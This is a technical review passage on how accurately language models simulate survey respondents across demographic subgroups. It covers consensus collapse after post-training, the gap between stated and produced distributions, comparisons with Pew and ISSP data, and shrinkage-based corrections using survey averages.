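Temperature is the closest thing to a pooling weight here, but lowering it moves estimates away from 50% instead of toward the population average. The result for a group depends on which side of 50% its probability lies and how far away it is. At temperature zero, a probability of 60% becomes 100%, whether it reflects thousands of interviews or a guess. The user can set the temperature without knowing how much groups differ.

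### Variation within and between groups

The total variance of people's answers is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages.

The between-group part corresponds to τ². For a yes-or-no question, we can calculate both parts by counting each supporter as 100 and each opponent as 0. The table shows what happens to two equal-sized groups when every member gets their group's most likely answer.

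| Groups | Answers | Within groups | Between groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | True | 2,400 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 60% and 40% | Likeliest | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 60% and 70% | True | 2,250 | 25 | 2,275 |
| 60% and 70% | Likeliest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the groups at 60% and 40%, the overall spread of the synthetic answers exactly matches that of the human answers, because the missing disagreement within groups is offset by an exaggerated difference between them. A researcher who compared only the overall spread would find no problem.

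Something similar seems to happen in post-training. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three base models, which had only been pretrained, with their post-trained versions. They had each model answer 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey in free text, in the voice of groups such as Republicans or Protestants, and used another model to sort the answers into the survey's options. The base models understated the differences between groups by about 30%, while the post-trained models made them about twice their real size. The post-trained models' answers were also 8 to 14 times as similar to each other in wording as the base models' answers were.

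Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5, so always taking the most likely answer can't explain the exaggeration. The choice of groups may have contributed, because four of the six were Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people and very conservative people, who often take opposite sides on economic questions. For groups that mostly agree, the models' answers could instead have been too similar. Companies don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on those.

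### Consensus collapse

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, September 2026) tracked the variety of synthetic answers through each stage of training. The study used 10,000 answers to six World Values Survey questions from twelve countries. For each respondent, Ziaei wrote a description of about 60 words covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and broad cultural values, and asked a model for that person's answer. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers, for each question in each country. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the human answers, and 0 means the model gives everyone the same answer.

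The main comparison used Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta, and the Tulu 3 models that other developers built from it. Ziaei also trained one of these on 100,000 survey answers, using DPO to favour each respondent's real answer over a different answer that someone else gave.

| Training stage | Exact answers correct | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
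| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained model plus survey data | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Across all countries, supervised instruction tuning cut the spread ratio from 1.22 to 0.59 and hardly improved accuracy. Survey fine-tuning made the model the most accurate of the sixteen that Ziaei tested, but reduced its spread ratio to 0.50. For Nigeria the ratio was only 0.11. Ziaei calls this loss of variety "consensus collapse".

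When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model gave the same answer, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 respondents after survey fine-tuning. Kenyans' own answers averaged 3.44 on the survey's scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), with a standard deviation of nearly 3.

Scoring models on their accuracy on individual answers encourages averaged opinions. A model that always gave the most common answer to each question, whoever the respondent was, would be right 52.6% of the time, more often than the base model or any Tulu model without survey data. Ziaei also tried reinforcement learning on a smaller model, where the reward was an answer's frequency among people in the same country divided by the frequency of the most common answer. If 60% choose A and 40% choose B, always answering A earns 1, while answering A 60% of the time earns about 0.87 on average. After this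 training, the spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

Fine-tuning on survey data lets real answers influence the model, but the training objective determines how far the model's answers move toward the most common one. Every country contributed more than 5,000 answers to the training set, though to different questions, so a lack of survey data didn't cause the collapse in Nigeria. A large sample would not cause a hierarchical model to make a group's members answer alike.

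Some narrowing is unavoidable when a model gives one best answer per person, because people with the same description often answer differently. Ziaei estimates that the descriptions explain only about a tenth of the variance within a country. Perfect predictions of the average answer for each description would therefore have a spread of about 0.31, for the same reason that shrunken estimates vary less than true values. The survey-trained model's answers had a spread well above this for the Western countries but below it for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, where they lacked even the differences that the short descriptions could have predicted.

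The base model's ratio of 1.22 means that its answers varied too much, and some of that variety was probably noise, so its spread isn't an ideal to return to. Ziaei's main tests always took the most likely answer, which can remove spread by itself. Sampling answers at temperatures up to 1 changed only 3.7% of the survey-trained model's answers and raised its spread from 0.50 to 0.51. But Ziaei didn't repeat this check on the Tulu models without survey data, so this way of choosing answers may explain part of the drop from 1.22 to 0.59. The study also used only six questions, all in English.

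### Stated and produced distributions

A researcher can ask a model what percentage of a group would choose each option, which gives a stated distribution. The researcher can also ask the model to answer as members of the group. Those answers, or the probabilities the model assigns to them, form a produced distribution. The two distributions often differ greatly.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose one option with a probability of 70% and another with 30%. It chose the first option in all 200 separate attempts. When asked for the distribution instead, it correctly stated 70% and 30%. That only required repeating numbers from the prompt, so their test on 100 Pew survey questions is more informative. They described 100 people to the model and collected one answer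 per person for each question. The resulting distributions differed from the real ones by an average of 46 points in total variation distance. A single request for the distribution of American opinion reduced the error to 22 points.

Descriptions that matched the survey's actual respondents didn't help, because the model kept giving the same answer to the same description. When Jang and colleagues repeated a sample of the prompts 50 times each, 57% produced the same answer every time. Raising the temperature couldn't fix this. In some of their tests with artificial distributions, the model favored the most likely option so strongly that recovering a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting available was 2.

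Jang and colleagues also tested where in training the problem arises. They gave a series of OLMo-2 models several target distributions and measured how far the models' answers were from the targets. The error was 24 points for the base model, 32 after supervised instruction tuning, 41 after preference training and 44 after reinforcement learning. More pretraining on text without instructions did not increase the error in Qwen2.5. A version of Mistral whose developers described only supervised tuning also did much worse than its base model.

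Preference training therefore can't be the only cause, despite Yu and colleagues' explanation. Ziaei's results also put most of the loss at the supervised stage. The two studies disagree about the effect of preference training, which increased the error in OLMo-2 but slightly restored the spread in Tulu. However, Jang and colleagues measured variation when the same prompt is repeated, while Ziaei measured variation between people with different descriptions.

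A post-trained model can still contain information about groups that its individual answers don't show. Jang and colleagues found that varying the wording and the order of the options reduced the error on the Pew questions from 46 to 36 points. The estimated gap between Democrats and Republicans also followed the real gap more closely from question to question. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that two of their three post-trained models stated distributions more accurately than the base versions, although all three were worse at producing them.

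In *Speak vs. Know* (October 2026), Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared the two kinds of distribution for 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. They asked three models to answer as a typical respondent from each place, and recorded the probability of each option. They also asked the models to state the percentages. The two distributions had different most likely answers for 37% of questions. Neither was clearly better at identifying people's most common answer.

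The stated distributions were closer to the human ones mainly because they were less concentrated. Liu and colleagues measured this with entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an equal split between the options. Average entropy was 0.77 for people, between 0.83 and 0.87 for the stated distributions, and between 0.17 and 0.51 for the produced ones. The stated distributions were too even, which can make a model seem to represent some groups well by accident. When OLMo-3.1-32B wasn't asked to represent any country, its stated opinions were closer to Mongolia's than to those of all but one of the other 65 places, although the model's training text contained almost no Mongolian. Mongolians' answers happened to be close to an equal split.

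Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions. The mixture keeps most of the stated distribution's shape but usually has the same most likely answer as the produced distribution. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, mixing raised agreement on the most likely answer from 72% to 96%, but it also increased the distance from human opinion from 29 to 34 points. The mixture may be useful for describing how a model will behave, but someone estimating a group's opinion would do better with the stated distribution alone. Liu and colleagues use one mixing weight for each model and set of questions, so the weight is the same for every group, regardless of how many of its members the survey interviewed.

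## How models' answers for subgroups compare with surveys

Training and decoding can make a language model's estimates for different groups too similar or too different, and comparisons with real surveys are needed to show which error is more common. Two comparisons from autumn 2026 disagree. In September, Smith reported that the synthetic respondents in Pew Research Center's experiment exaggerated the differences between groups. In November, Wang and colleagues reported that models made groups look far more alike than they are, and one of their two surveys came from Pew's panel.

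### A regression given the same information

Wang and colleagues used two surveys of Americans. The first was a 2019 Pew panel survey about economic inequality, from which they took 1,000 respondents and 63 questions. The second was the US part of the 2023 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), with 1,513 respondents and 27 questions on subjects such as national pride, immigration and trust in institutions.

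For each person and question, the researchers gave a model the person's answers to eight other questions and a profile of 15 characteristics, including age, income and religion. The model returned a probability for every possible answer, and the researchers averaged these over a group's members to get the group's estimate. Eleven of the models have public weights and 7 to 72 billion parameters. Three commercial models answered only the Pew questions.

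The researchers also fitted a regression for each question, using the same eight answers and the same profile as predictors. They fitted it to four-fifths of the respondents and predicted the answers of the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth in turn. The regression also shrinks, because a penalty on large coefficients pulls the effect of each characteristic toward zero. But the amount of shrinkage depends on the data, since the researchers chose the penalty strength that best predicted held-out answers.

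The regression gives a standard for judging the models. Religion may be a weak predictor of views on trade policy, in which case a good estimator would put religious groups close together. But if the regression shows a wide gap between two groups and a language model given the same profile information predicts almost none, the model has failed to use information in the profile.

The main comparison covers cases where two groups' survey answers differed by at least 5 points and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The Pew survey had 1,281 such differences and the ISSP had 1,268. Wang and colleagues divided each model's estimate of a difference by the human difference. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was the right size, 0 means the model estimated no difference, and a negative ratio means it put the groups in the wrong order.

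The median model had a median ratio of 0.21 in both surveys, so if two groups were really 20 points apart, it would typically put them about 4 points apart. The regression's ratio was 0.74 in the Pew survey and 0.55 in the ISSP, so it would put the same two groups about 15 and 11 points apart, respectively.

In the Pew survey, for example, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to think that the federal government need not give priority to reducing inequality. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, although the prompt stated each person's race. The regression estimated a gap of 17 points.

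The models' estimates of opinion in the whole sample were also far off. When the models were given only each person's earlier answers, their estimates were 22 to 51 points from the real distribution in total variation distance, compared with about 2 points for the regression. Adding the profile reduced the median model's error by less than a point.

### How much flattening the data justify

A ratio below 1 doesn't by itself show that a model flattens too much, partly because of how the researchers selected the differences. They included a pair of groups only if the survey showed a large, significant gap, which favours pairs whose gap looks larger than it is because of sampling error. Suppose one group has 100 respondents, another has 200, and the question divides people about evenly. The standard error of the difference is then about 6 points. If the true differences between such pairs vary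 around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the survey will overstate the selected differences, and even an estimator that gave every true difference exactly would have a median ratio of only about 0.73.

Shrinkage is another reason, because good estimates from limited data understate true differences on average. The regression's ratio reflects both the selection and the regression's own shrinkage, so it is a fairer standard than a ratio of 1.

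In the Pew survey, the median model's differences between groups were 79% too small, and those of the regression, which was fitted to real answers, were 26% too small. The regression therefore produced about a third as much flattening as the model. In the ISSP, the regression's differences were 45% too small, which was more than half of the model's flattening. The survey data do not justify the model's additional flattening in either survey. These proportions are rough because they compare medians over many different pairs of groups.

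These comparisons may also be somewhat unfair to the models, because the regression was fitted to the same sample that supplied the human differences. If the Catholics in that sample happened to be unusually conservative, fitting the regression to four-fifths of them would carry some of that chance difference into its predictions for the rest. No language model could predict such a chance difference. A regression fitted to a separate sample would probably have had a lower ratio.

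The regression also had hundreds of answers to the question it was predicting, while the models had none. A pollster with no data on a question might sensibly predict small differences between groups, but caution would not explain why models often put groups in the wrong order. About one in nine of the differences the models detected pointed the wrong way, while the regression reversed none. Wang and colleagues also found that four of the five larger open models reversed more differences with the profile than without it.

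Results vary very widely across models, which the median model's results don't show. In the table, a difference counts as reproduced if the estimate has the right direction, is at least 5 points and has a 95% interval that excludes zero.

| Estimator | Ratio, Pew | Reproduced, Pew | Ratio, ISSP | Reproduced, ISSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 33% | 0.05 | 23% |
| Median of eleven open models | 0.21 | 42% | 0.21 | 38% |
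| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.64 | 59% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.64 | 59% | 0.49 | 54% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.85 | 60% | 0.64 | 52% |
| Regression | 0.74 | 82% | 0.55 | 80% |

Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had a higher ratio than the regression in both surveys, so its typical difference wasn't too small by this standard. It still reproduced far fewer of the real differences than the regression did. Its estimates varied between groups by about the right amount, but often for the wrong groups or questions. Constrained estimates, which are stretched to restore their spread, would not correct this.

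In each of the five families tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 points more of the Pew differences than the smaller one. However, average error was a poor guide to whether a model reproduced these differences. The profile reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average error on them by 1.9 points, but the model also reversed the direction of 104 more of them.

### Circumstances and attitudes

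The Pew survey asked about people's circumstances, such as whether they had savings or medical debt, and about their attitudes, such as what the government should provide. The median model reproduced 76% of the 474 differences in circumstances but only 22% of the 807 differences in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively.

Models reproduced fewer differences in attitudes than in circumstances, even when the differences were large. Among differences of at least 20 points, the median model reproduced 92% of those in circumstances and 34% of those in attitudes, while the regression reproduced 99% and 94%. The table shows the percentage of differences reproduced for each characteristic, with the eleven open models combined.

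| Characteristic | Circumstances, models | Circumstances, regression | Attitudes, models | Attitudes, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 83% | 99% | 42% | 83% |
| Education | 84% | 97% | 28% | 75% |
| Race or ethnicity | 82% | 94% | 46% | 86% |
| Marital status | 71% | 89% | 27% | 80% |
| Age | 59% | 96% | 23% | 82% |
| Religious affiliation | 58% | 78% | 18% | 77% |
| Religious attendance | 30% | 71% | 20% | 80% |

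Wang and colleagues suggest that people's circumstances follow closely from their income, age and education, while attitudes vary widely within every group. For example, anyone could guess that people with high incomes are more likely to own shares, without knowing anything about public opinion. The split between questions about circumstances and questions about attitudes was exploratory and came from looking at differences by race, so the race row is not an independent test of it.

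The problem is clearest for religion. For differences between religious groups, the median model had a median ratio of 0.63 on circumstances and 0.00 on attitudes. Its answers thus typically showed no difference in attitudes between two religious groups, as would happen under complete pooling. The regression reproduced 77% of these differences, about the same share as for most other characteristics, so respondents' answers clearly contained the information needed to reproduce them.

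In the ISSP, which asked mainly about attitudes, the ratio for differences between ethnic origins was 0.01. Almost half of the ethnic-origin differences that the models did detect had the wrong sign. For example, respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, but six of the eleven models estimated the opposite. Similarly, Catholics in the Pew survey were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models put atheists above Catholics.

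Shrinkage toward an average can reduce such gaps but cannot reverse them when the groups have similar amounts of data, so a reversal in that case must have some other source of error. Wang and colleagues consider the reversals by ethnic origin consistent with associations the models learned from text.

Each group needed at least 30 valid answers to be included in these results, so the small religious minority with 25 respondents in the poll would have been left out. The researchers also left out combinations of characteristics, such as young Black Catholics. They expect flattening could be worse for small groups and combinations, since models may have the least text to draw on for them.

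### Answers that follow the label

A synthetic panel can reproduce a known difference between rich and poor respondents because the model draws on each person's other survey answers or because it responds to the words "household income" in the profile. Wang and colleagues separated these two effects by giving the model each person's own eight answers with another respondent's profile.

When they grouped the predictions by the profiles shown in the prompts, the median model reproduced 36% of the human differences in the Pew survey and 25% in the ISSP. When they grouped the same predictions by respondents' actual characteristics, it reproduced 12% in both surveys, so the predicted differences mostly followed the profiles in the prompts.

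For example, respondents with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to hold stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the median model, the gap was 51 points between people shown with these two incomes, but only 2 points between people who actually had them.

Some of this is reasonable, because a model told that somebody is rich should expect them to own more shares. The regression also followed the label when it received the swapped profiles, but it drew more on the people themselves. When the researchers grouped its predictions by actual characteristics, the predictions reproduced 27% of the Pew differences and 15% of the ISSP differences.

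Given only a person's eight answers, the median model reproduced 23% of the Pew differences. Adding the correct profile raised this to 42%. Adding a swapped profile from a stranger lowered it to 12%, so the false profile outweighed some of the real evidence in the person's answers.

More evidence about each person may not solve this. Wang and colleagues report that *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that synthetic versions of people responded much the same whether they were built from hundreds of the person's answers or only from demographics. A hierarchical model would have given more weight to a person's own answers as their number grew.

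When a model is given a group's label, its answers may reflect what outsiders think of that group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared models' answers with text from people speaking as members of a group and from outsiders imitating members. It tested four models on six measures, which gives 24 comparisons per group. On one set of questions, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The result for White people was much weaker on another set of questions, at 15 of 48 comparisons.

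That study used "flatten" to mean that a group's members sound too alike, whereas Wang and colleagues use it to mean that the differences between groups are too small. The two problems can occur separately. A model that answers from a group label can easily make the group's members sound too alike while exaggerating how much the group differs from others.

Companies and researchers often validate a synthetic panel by showing that it reproduces known demographic patterns. Label-following also weakens this check, because a model can pass much of it without using anything that individual respondents said. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that synthetic respondents may recover broad patterns tied to the traits in their descriptions, but that anyone studying variation within a segment needs to check that variation directly.

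### Pew's opposite result

Pew built its digital twins from much the same kind of information, but Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and portrayed some opinions as nearly universal. The estimates were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

A large error for one group can occur whether the twins exaggerate the difference between groups or flatten it. Suppose 70% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats support a policy. Putting Republicans at 90% would exaggerate the difference and putting them at 50% would flatten it, but the error for Republicans would be 20 points in both cases.

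Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers obtained the answers. Pew drew one answer from each twin, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged probabilities. They acknowledge that drawing single answers can turn a common attitude into a nearly unanimous one and might enlarge the small differences they found.

Suppose, for example, that true support for a policy is 40% in one group and 60% in another. A model gives members of the first group probabilities of support that average 48%, and members of the second group probabilities that average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5 points within each group. Averaging these probabilities gives a difference of 4 points, a fifth of the true 20-point difference. But if each synthetic respondent gives the more likely answer, about 34% of the first group and 66% of the second will support the policy. That difference is about 31 points, roughly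 one and a half times the true one.

Drawing answers at random according to the model's probabilities would leave the expected difference at 4 points. So single answers exaggerate the difference only if they favour the likelier option more than the probabilities do, for instance because of a low temperature. Jang, Kim and Lee found that chat models tend to repeat one answer, but a model that always repeats an answer may also give it almost all the probability. Averaging the probabilities would then change little, so this explanation is plausible but incomplete.

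Single answers can also erase differences between groups. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) described up to 500 Americans to each of five models by gender, age, region and education, and asked which of 13 life events each person had experienced. Two of the models produced no synthetic respondents who had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had, so any differences between groups on that question disappeared.

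The two studies also compare different characteristics. The profiles that Wang and colleagues used did not include party or ideology, so their main results don't compare Republicans with Democrats. Pew compared its twins by party, race and age. Party names are strong cues for a model, and most of the groups in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, where post-trained models doubled the real differences, were partisan or ideological. A model could easily exaggerate party differences while flattening religious ones.

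The selection rule also makes flattening look more common, in two ways. Wang and colleagues kept only pairs of groups that clearly differ in the survey, which excluded pairs that really agree. If two religious groups differ by 1 point and a model puts them 15 points apart, the ratio leaves out that error, but a study that included every pair would count it as exaggeration. The rule also inflates the human differences in the pairs that remain.

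Ratto's study covered ten surveys from the United States and Canada and seven topics, including health, crime and technology. The three leading models compressed differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, which suggests that neither pattern is universal. Sometimes different models misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

The effect of question type isn't settled. Ratto found that on particular questions the models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. This seems to conflict with the finding that models keep differences in circumstances. The choice of questions may explain the conflict, since debts and savings depend closely on income and age, while access to services also depends on where people live and how institutions treat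 them. A direct test would measure how well a profile predicts people's answers to each question and check whether the models' errors vary with it.

Some of the flattening may also come from how models answer rather than from what they have learned. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang used models' internal activity to predict the opinions of 22 demographic groups. These predictions matched human answers 52% to 66% better than the models' ordinary outputs did. An earlier study of ChatGPT, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, found that minor changes in wording changed the distribution of synthetic answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months.

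### Comparisons with the survey average

Complete pooling gives every group the survey's overall average, so it uses no information about individual groups. A language model with useful information about them should give more accurate estimates than complete pooling.

The three leading models in Ratto's study did worse. They also rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

Doudkin obtained a similar result for much narrower groups. The first test used three combinations of gender, age, region and education whose results nobody had published. Using the national figures for these groups gave an average error of 7.00 points per life event, compared with 7.65 for the better of two ways of questioning the models. A second test used thirty more combinations and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

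| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic respondents choose the events that apply | 11.36 points | 12.14 points |
| Synthetic respondents give a probability for each event | 6.08 points | 5.09 points |
| National figures used for every group | 4.85 points | 4.85 points |

Asking the models for probabilities removed most of their disadvantage, so the way of asking mattered more than which of the two models was used. When the synthetic respondents chose events, only four or five of the 13 events varied across the groups.

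The second test is exploratory, because Doudkin designed it after seeing the first result and chose the groups to cover a wide range of differences. Choosing groups because they look unusual also inflates their apparent distance from the average. To check the first test, Doudkin recalculated the true values using a random half of the respondents in each group, and the national figures still did slightly better, at 6.97 against 7.52. Doudkin has a commercial interest in synthetic panels, which makes this negative result somewhat more credible.

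A model can capture how groups differ and still be less accurate than the population average if its estimates are all too high or too low by a similar amount. Doudkin found some evidence of this. For a typical life event, the models' deviations from their own average across groups correlated with the real deviations at 0.79 and 0.86. These figures are upper bounds because the groups were chosen to differ, but they suggest that much of the error came from getting the overall level wrong.

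The baseline also needs a survey. If no survey has asked a question, there is no average to use, and a researcher can't tell in advance how far off a model's level is. A researcher who has the average can use it to correct the model.

A model's accuracy for the whole country is weak evidence of its accuracy for subgroups. When Doudkin asked models directly for national percentages, without synthetic respondents, the average error across nine comparisons was 6.27 points. Panels of synthetic respondents who chose their answers had an error of 12.39 points. A company could therefore match published national results without simulating anyone, so a match is no evidence that its synthetic respondents resemble real people.

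### Which groups have the largest errors

Across all its topics, Ratto found that models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Pew's results for Black adults fit this pattern. Its results for Republicans fit less well, since Republicans are a large group and not generally disadvantaged.

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has published several tests of synthetic samples. The first, G. Elliott Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, reported an average error of 8 points across demographic subgroups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* found that overall estimates came within 4 points on frequently asked political questions, but subgroup errors averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest subgroups. After the fourth test, Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* concluded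 that synthetic samples can recover the broad structure of partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions, but still fail for subgroups and on almost everything else.

The company has a commercial reason to find fault with synthetic respondents, but its results broadly agree with those of Pew and academic researchers. The figures for the smallest groups are less reliable, because the human benchmark is noisy too. If a group has 25 real respondents and is evenly divided on a question, the survey result differs from the true value by 8 points on average. Even a model that gave the true value would appear to be wrong by that much. With five respondents, the average gap would be about 18 points, and a gap of 30 or more would be fairly common.

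Sampling error can't explain much of the error for larger groups. With 500 respondents under simple random sampling, it would produce an average gap of less than 2 percentage points. To compare models' errors for small and large groups fairly, a researcher has to subtract the survey's sampling error, as statisticians do when they estimate between-group variance.

### Getting the direction right

Models do better when they only have to predict whether a group is more or less supportive than the country as a whole. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, two of Anthropic's more capable models, on groups from recent European opinion surveys. The groups differed from the national figure by more than sampling noise in 382 cases. The two models got the direction right in 79% to 83% of these cases, compared with 77% for a statistical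 model based on demographics.

The score counts an answer equal to the national figure as half right. The Claude models gave such answers for 14% to 20% of the differences, which is complete pooling for groups that the survey had found to be really different. When the models' answers departed from the national figure, they were in the right direction 87% to 88% of the time. Their average error for a group's whole distribution of answers was about 6 points, slightly lower than the statistical model's.

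These results are much better than most of the models Wang and colleagues tested achieved. Stronger models probably explain some of the improvement, but the tasks also differed. A model that estimates a 1-point difference when the real difference is 20 points gets full credit for direction, but the ratio of its estimate to the real difference is only 0.05.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) gives further evidence that models can predict the direction of group differences. It tested preregistered hypotheses by comparing simulated answers to new questions with the answers people gave in 2026. Across 22 questions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual average answers was 0.71. The simulated answers also predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four group characteristics tested.

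Because of sampling noise, even a perfect prediction would not correlate perfectly with the survey. To find the limit for any method, the researchers split the human respondents into random halves 1,000 times and measured how closely the group differences in one half matched those in the other. With this limit reported, readers can better tell whether a model missed a real difference or the survey was too small to show one reliably.

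## Correcting a model's subgroup answers with survey data

Part of a language model's error for a group usually comes from getting the national figure wrong. If a survey has measured that figure, a researcher can use the survey's value and take only the differences between groups from the model. Whether this helps depends on how large the model's differences are and how closely they follow the real ones.

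### When a model's answer beats the population average

Let m_j be the distance between the model's answer for group j and the model's own average across groups. The researcher estimates the group's value as μ + m_j, which removes the model's overall bias. The remaining error is m_j − δ_j, where δ_j is the group's true deviation. If the model's deviations have a standard deviation of s, the true deviations have a standard deviation of τ, and the correlation between the two is r, then the average squared error across groups is

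s² − 2rsτ + τ².

Complete pooling, which gives every group the population average, has an error of τ². The model therefore does better only if s² is smaller than 2rsτ, which means

s < 2rτ.

If a model's subgroup deviations from the population average correlate with the real ones at r = 0.39, their spread must be less than 0.78 times the real spread for the model to be more accurate than the population average. If the two spreads are equal, the correlation must be above 0.5. If the model's spread is twice the real one, the model can at best match the population average's accuracy, even with a perfect correlation.

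The researcher can also multiply the model's deviations by some number a before adding them. The error is then a²s² − 2arsτ + τ², and setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best multiplier:

a = rτ/s.

With this multiplier, the average squared error is τ²(1 − r²), so using the model's answers reduces it by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.39 reduces it by about 15%. If τ is 10 points, the average squared error falls from 100 to about 85, and the typical error falls from 10 points to 9.2.

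The table shows the average squared error when τ is 10 points and the researcher adds the model's deviations without rescaling them. Complete pooling would give 100 in every row.

| Spread of the model's deviations | Correlation of 0.39 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 88 | 72 |
| 4 points | 85 | 52 |
| 8 points | 102 | 36 |
| 10 points | 122 | 40 |
| 20 points | 344 | 180 |

A model that is only weakly correlated with real opinion should therefore predict small differences. This matters for models that flatten differences between groups, such as the median model that Wang and colleagues tested, which typically put groups only 0.21 times as far apart as the surveys did. This ratio depends on the correlation as well as the spread, since the model's deviation is on average rs/τ times the true one. With a correlation of 0.39, a ratio of 0.21 would mean that the model's spread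 is 54% of the real one. The best multiplier would then be about 0.7, so the researcher should shrink the model's differences further. Multiplying them by five to offset the flattening would raise the average squared error to about 615.

The pooling weight is a special case of this multiplier. The direct estimates have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²) around the average and a correlation of τ/√(τ² + σ²) with the true values. Putting these into the formula gives τ²/(τ² + σ²), the usual weight on a group's own data. The same rule determines how far to trust a model's answer or a small sample because both are imperfect signals of a group's deviation.

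To find the multiplier, the researcher needs questions that people have already answered. The human figures for small groups are noisy, which lowers their correlation with the model's answers but raises their spread by the same factor. The two effects cancel in rτ/s, so the noise doesn't bias the multiplier, but it does make the benefit look smaller. If half of the variance in the human figures is sampling error, a true correlation of 0.39 will look like 0.28, and the apparent gain will be 8% instead of 15%.

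A single question gives a poor estimate of the multiplier. With twenty groups, a correlation of 0.39 has a standard error of about 0.2. Combining many questions helps only if the new question resembles them. Wang and colleagues' models preserved differences in people's circumstances much better than differences in attitudes, so a multiplier estimated from questions about savings and debts would be too large for a question about what the government should do. Wang and colleagues recommend that survey organisations test a model on their past questions, separately for each characteristic and type of question.

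The researcher can then shrink each group's survey result toward its corrected prediction instead of the population average. Suppose a model's deviations from its average have a spread of 10 points and a correlation of 0.39 with the real deviations, and the small religious minority is 20 points below the model's average. The corrected prediction is 55 − 0.39 × 20, or about 47%. The remaining variance around such predictions is 85, so the group's 25 respondents get 46% of the weight, and the combined estimate is about 39%. The average squared error for groups of this size falls from 50 to 46. The corrected prediction counts as much as about 29 respondents from the group, compared with 25 for the population average. With a correlation of 0.8, it would count as much as 69, and the average squared error would be 26.

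Correlations that high may be possible on some questions. Doudkin's two models had correlations of about 0.8 or more. These are upper bounds, but with correlations near them, predictions could improve a lot once a survey supplies the overall level.

### Predicting departures from a known figure

A model can also learn the size of the adjustment during training. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Umair Mehmood Imam compared the Claude models with one built for this purpose. The purpose-built model takes a question, a description of a group and a reference distribution, normally the national result for the same question. It predicts how the group differs from the reference. If the learned adjustment is zero, the output is the reference.

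Imam further trained an open-weight language model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries. The results covered over 10,000 questions and gave the share of each group, such as women aged 25 to 34, that chose each answer. The training target was the group's actual distribution of answers, so consistently exaggerating or flattening differences between groups would have increased the training error.

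On opinion surveys of a kind it had seen in training, the model correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the real group differences, about as many as the Claude models did. Imam also tested it on 278 questions that were not in the training data, though nearly all came from familiar series of surveys. Imam compared it with a statistical model that adds a group's typical departure on earlier questions to the national figure, and with a simpler method that adds the group's most recent published departure. The table gives the average error for a group's whole distribution of answers, measured by total variation distance. The second column covers surveys conducted after the release of the language model that Imam started from, most of which repeated earlier questions.

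| Method | 278 new questions | Later surveys |
|---|---|---|
| National figure for every group | 5.6 points | 5.1 points |
| National figure plus the group's last departure | 5.5 points | 4.1 points |
| Statistical model | 5.1 points | 5.0 points |
| Imam's model | 4.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | – | 3.7 to 3.9 points |

Imam's model had 19% less error on the new questions than complete pooling. A correlation of about 0.6 between its predicted departures from the population average and the real ones would produce roughly this reduction, if the predictions were scaled as well as possible. On a sample of the new questions, the Claude models had errors of 3.3 and 3.7 points, against 4.7 for Imam's model. When a survey repeated a question, the group's earlier results predicted its answers better than Imam's model did.

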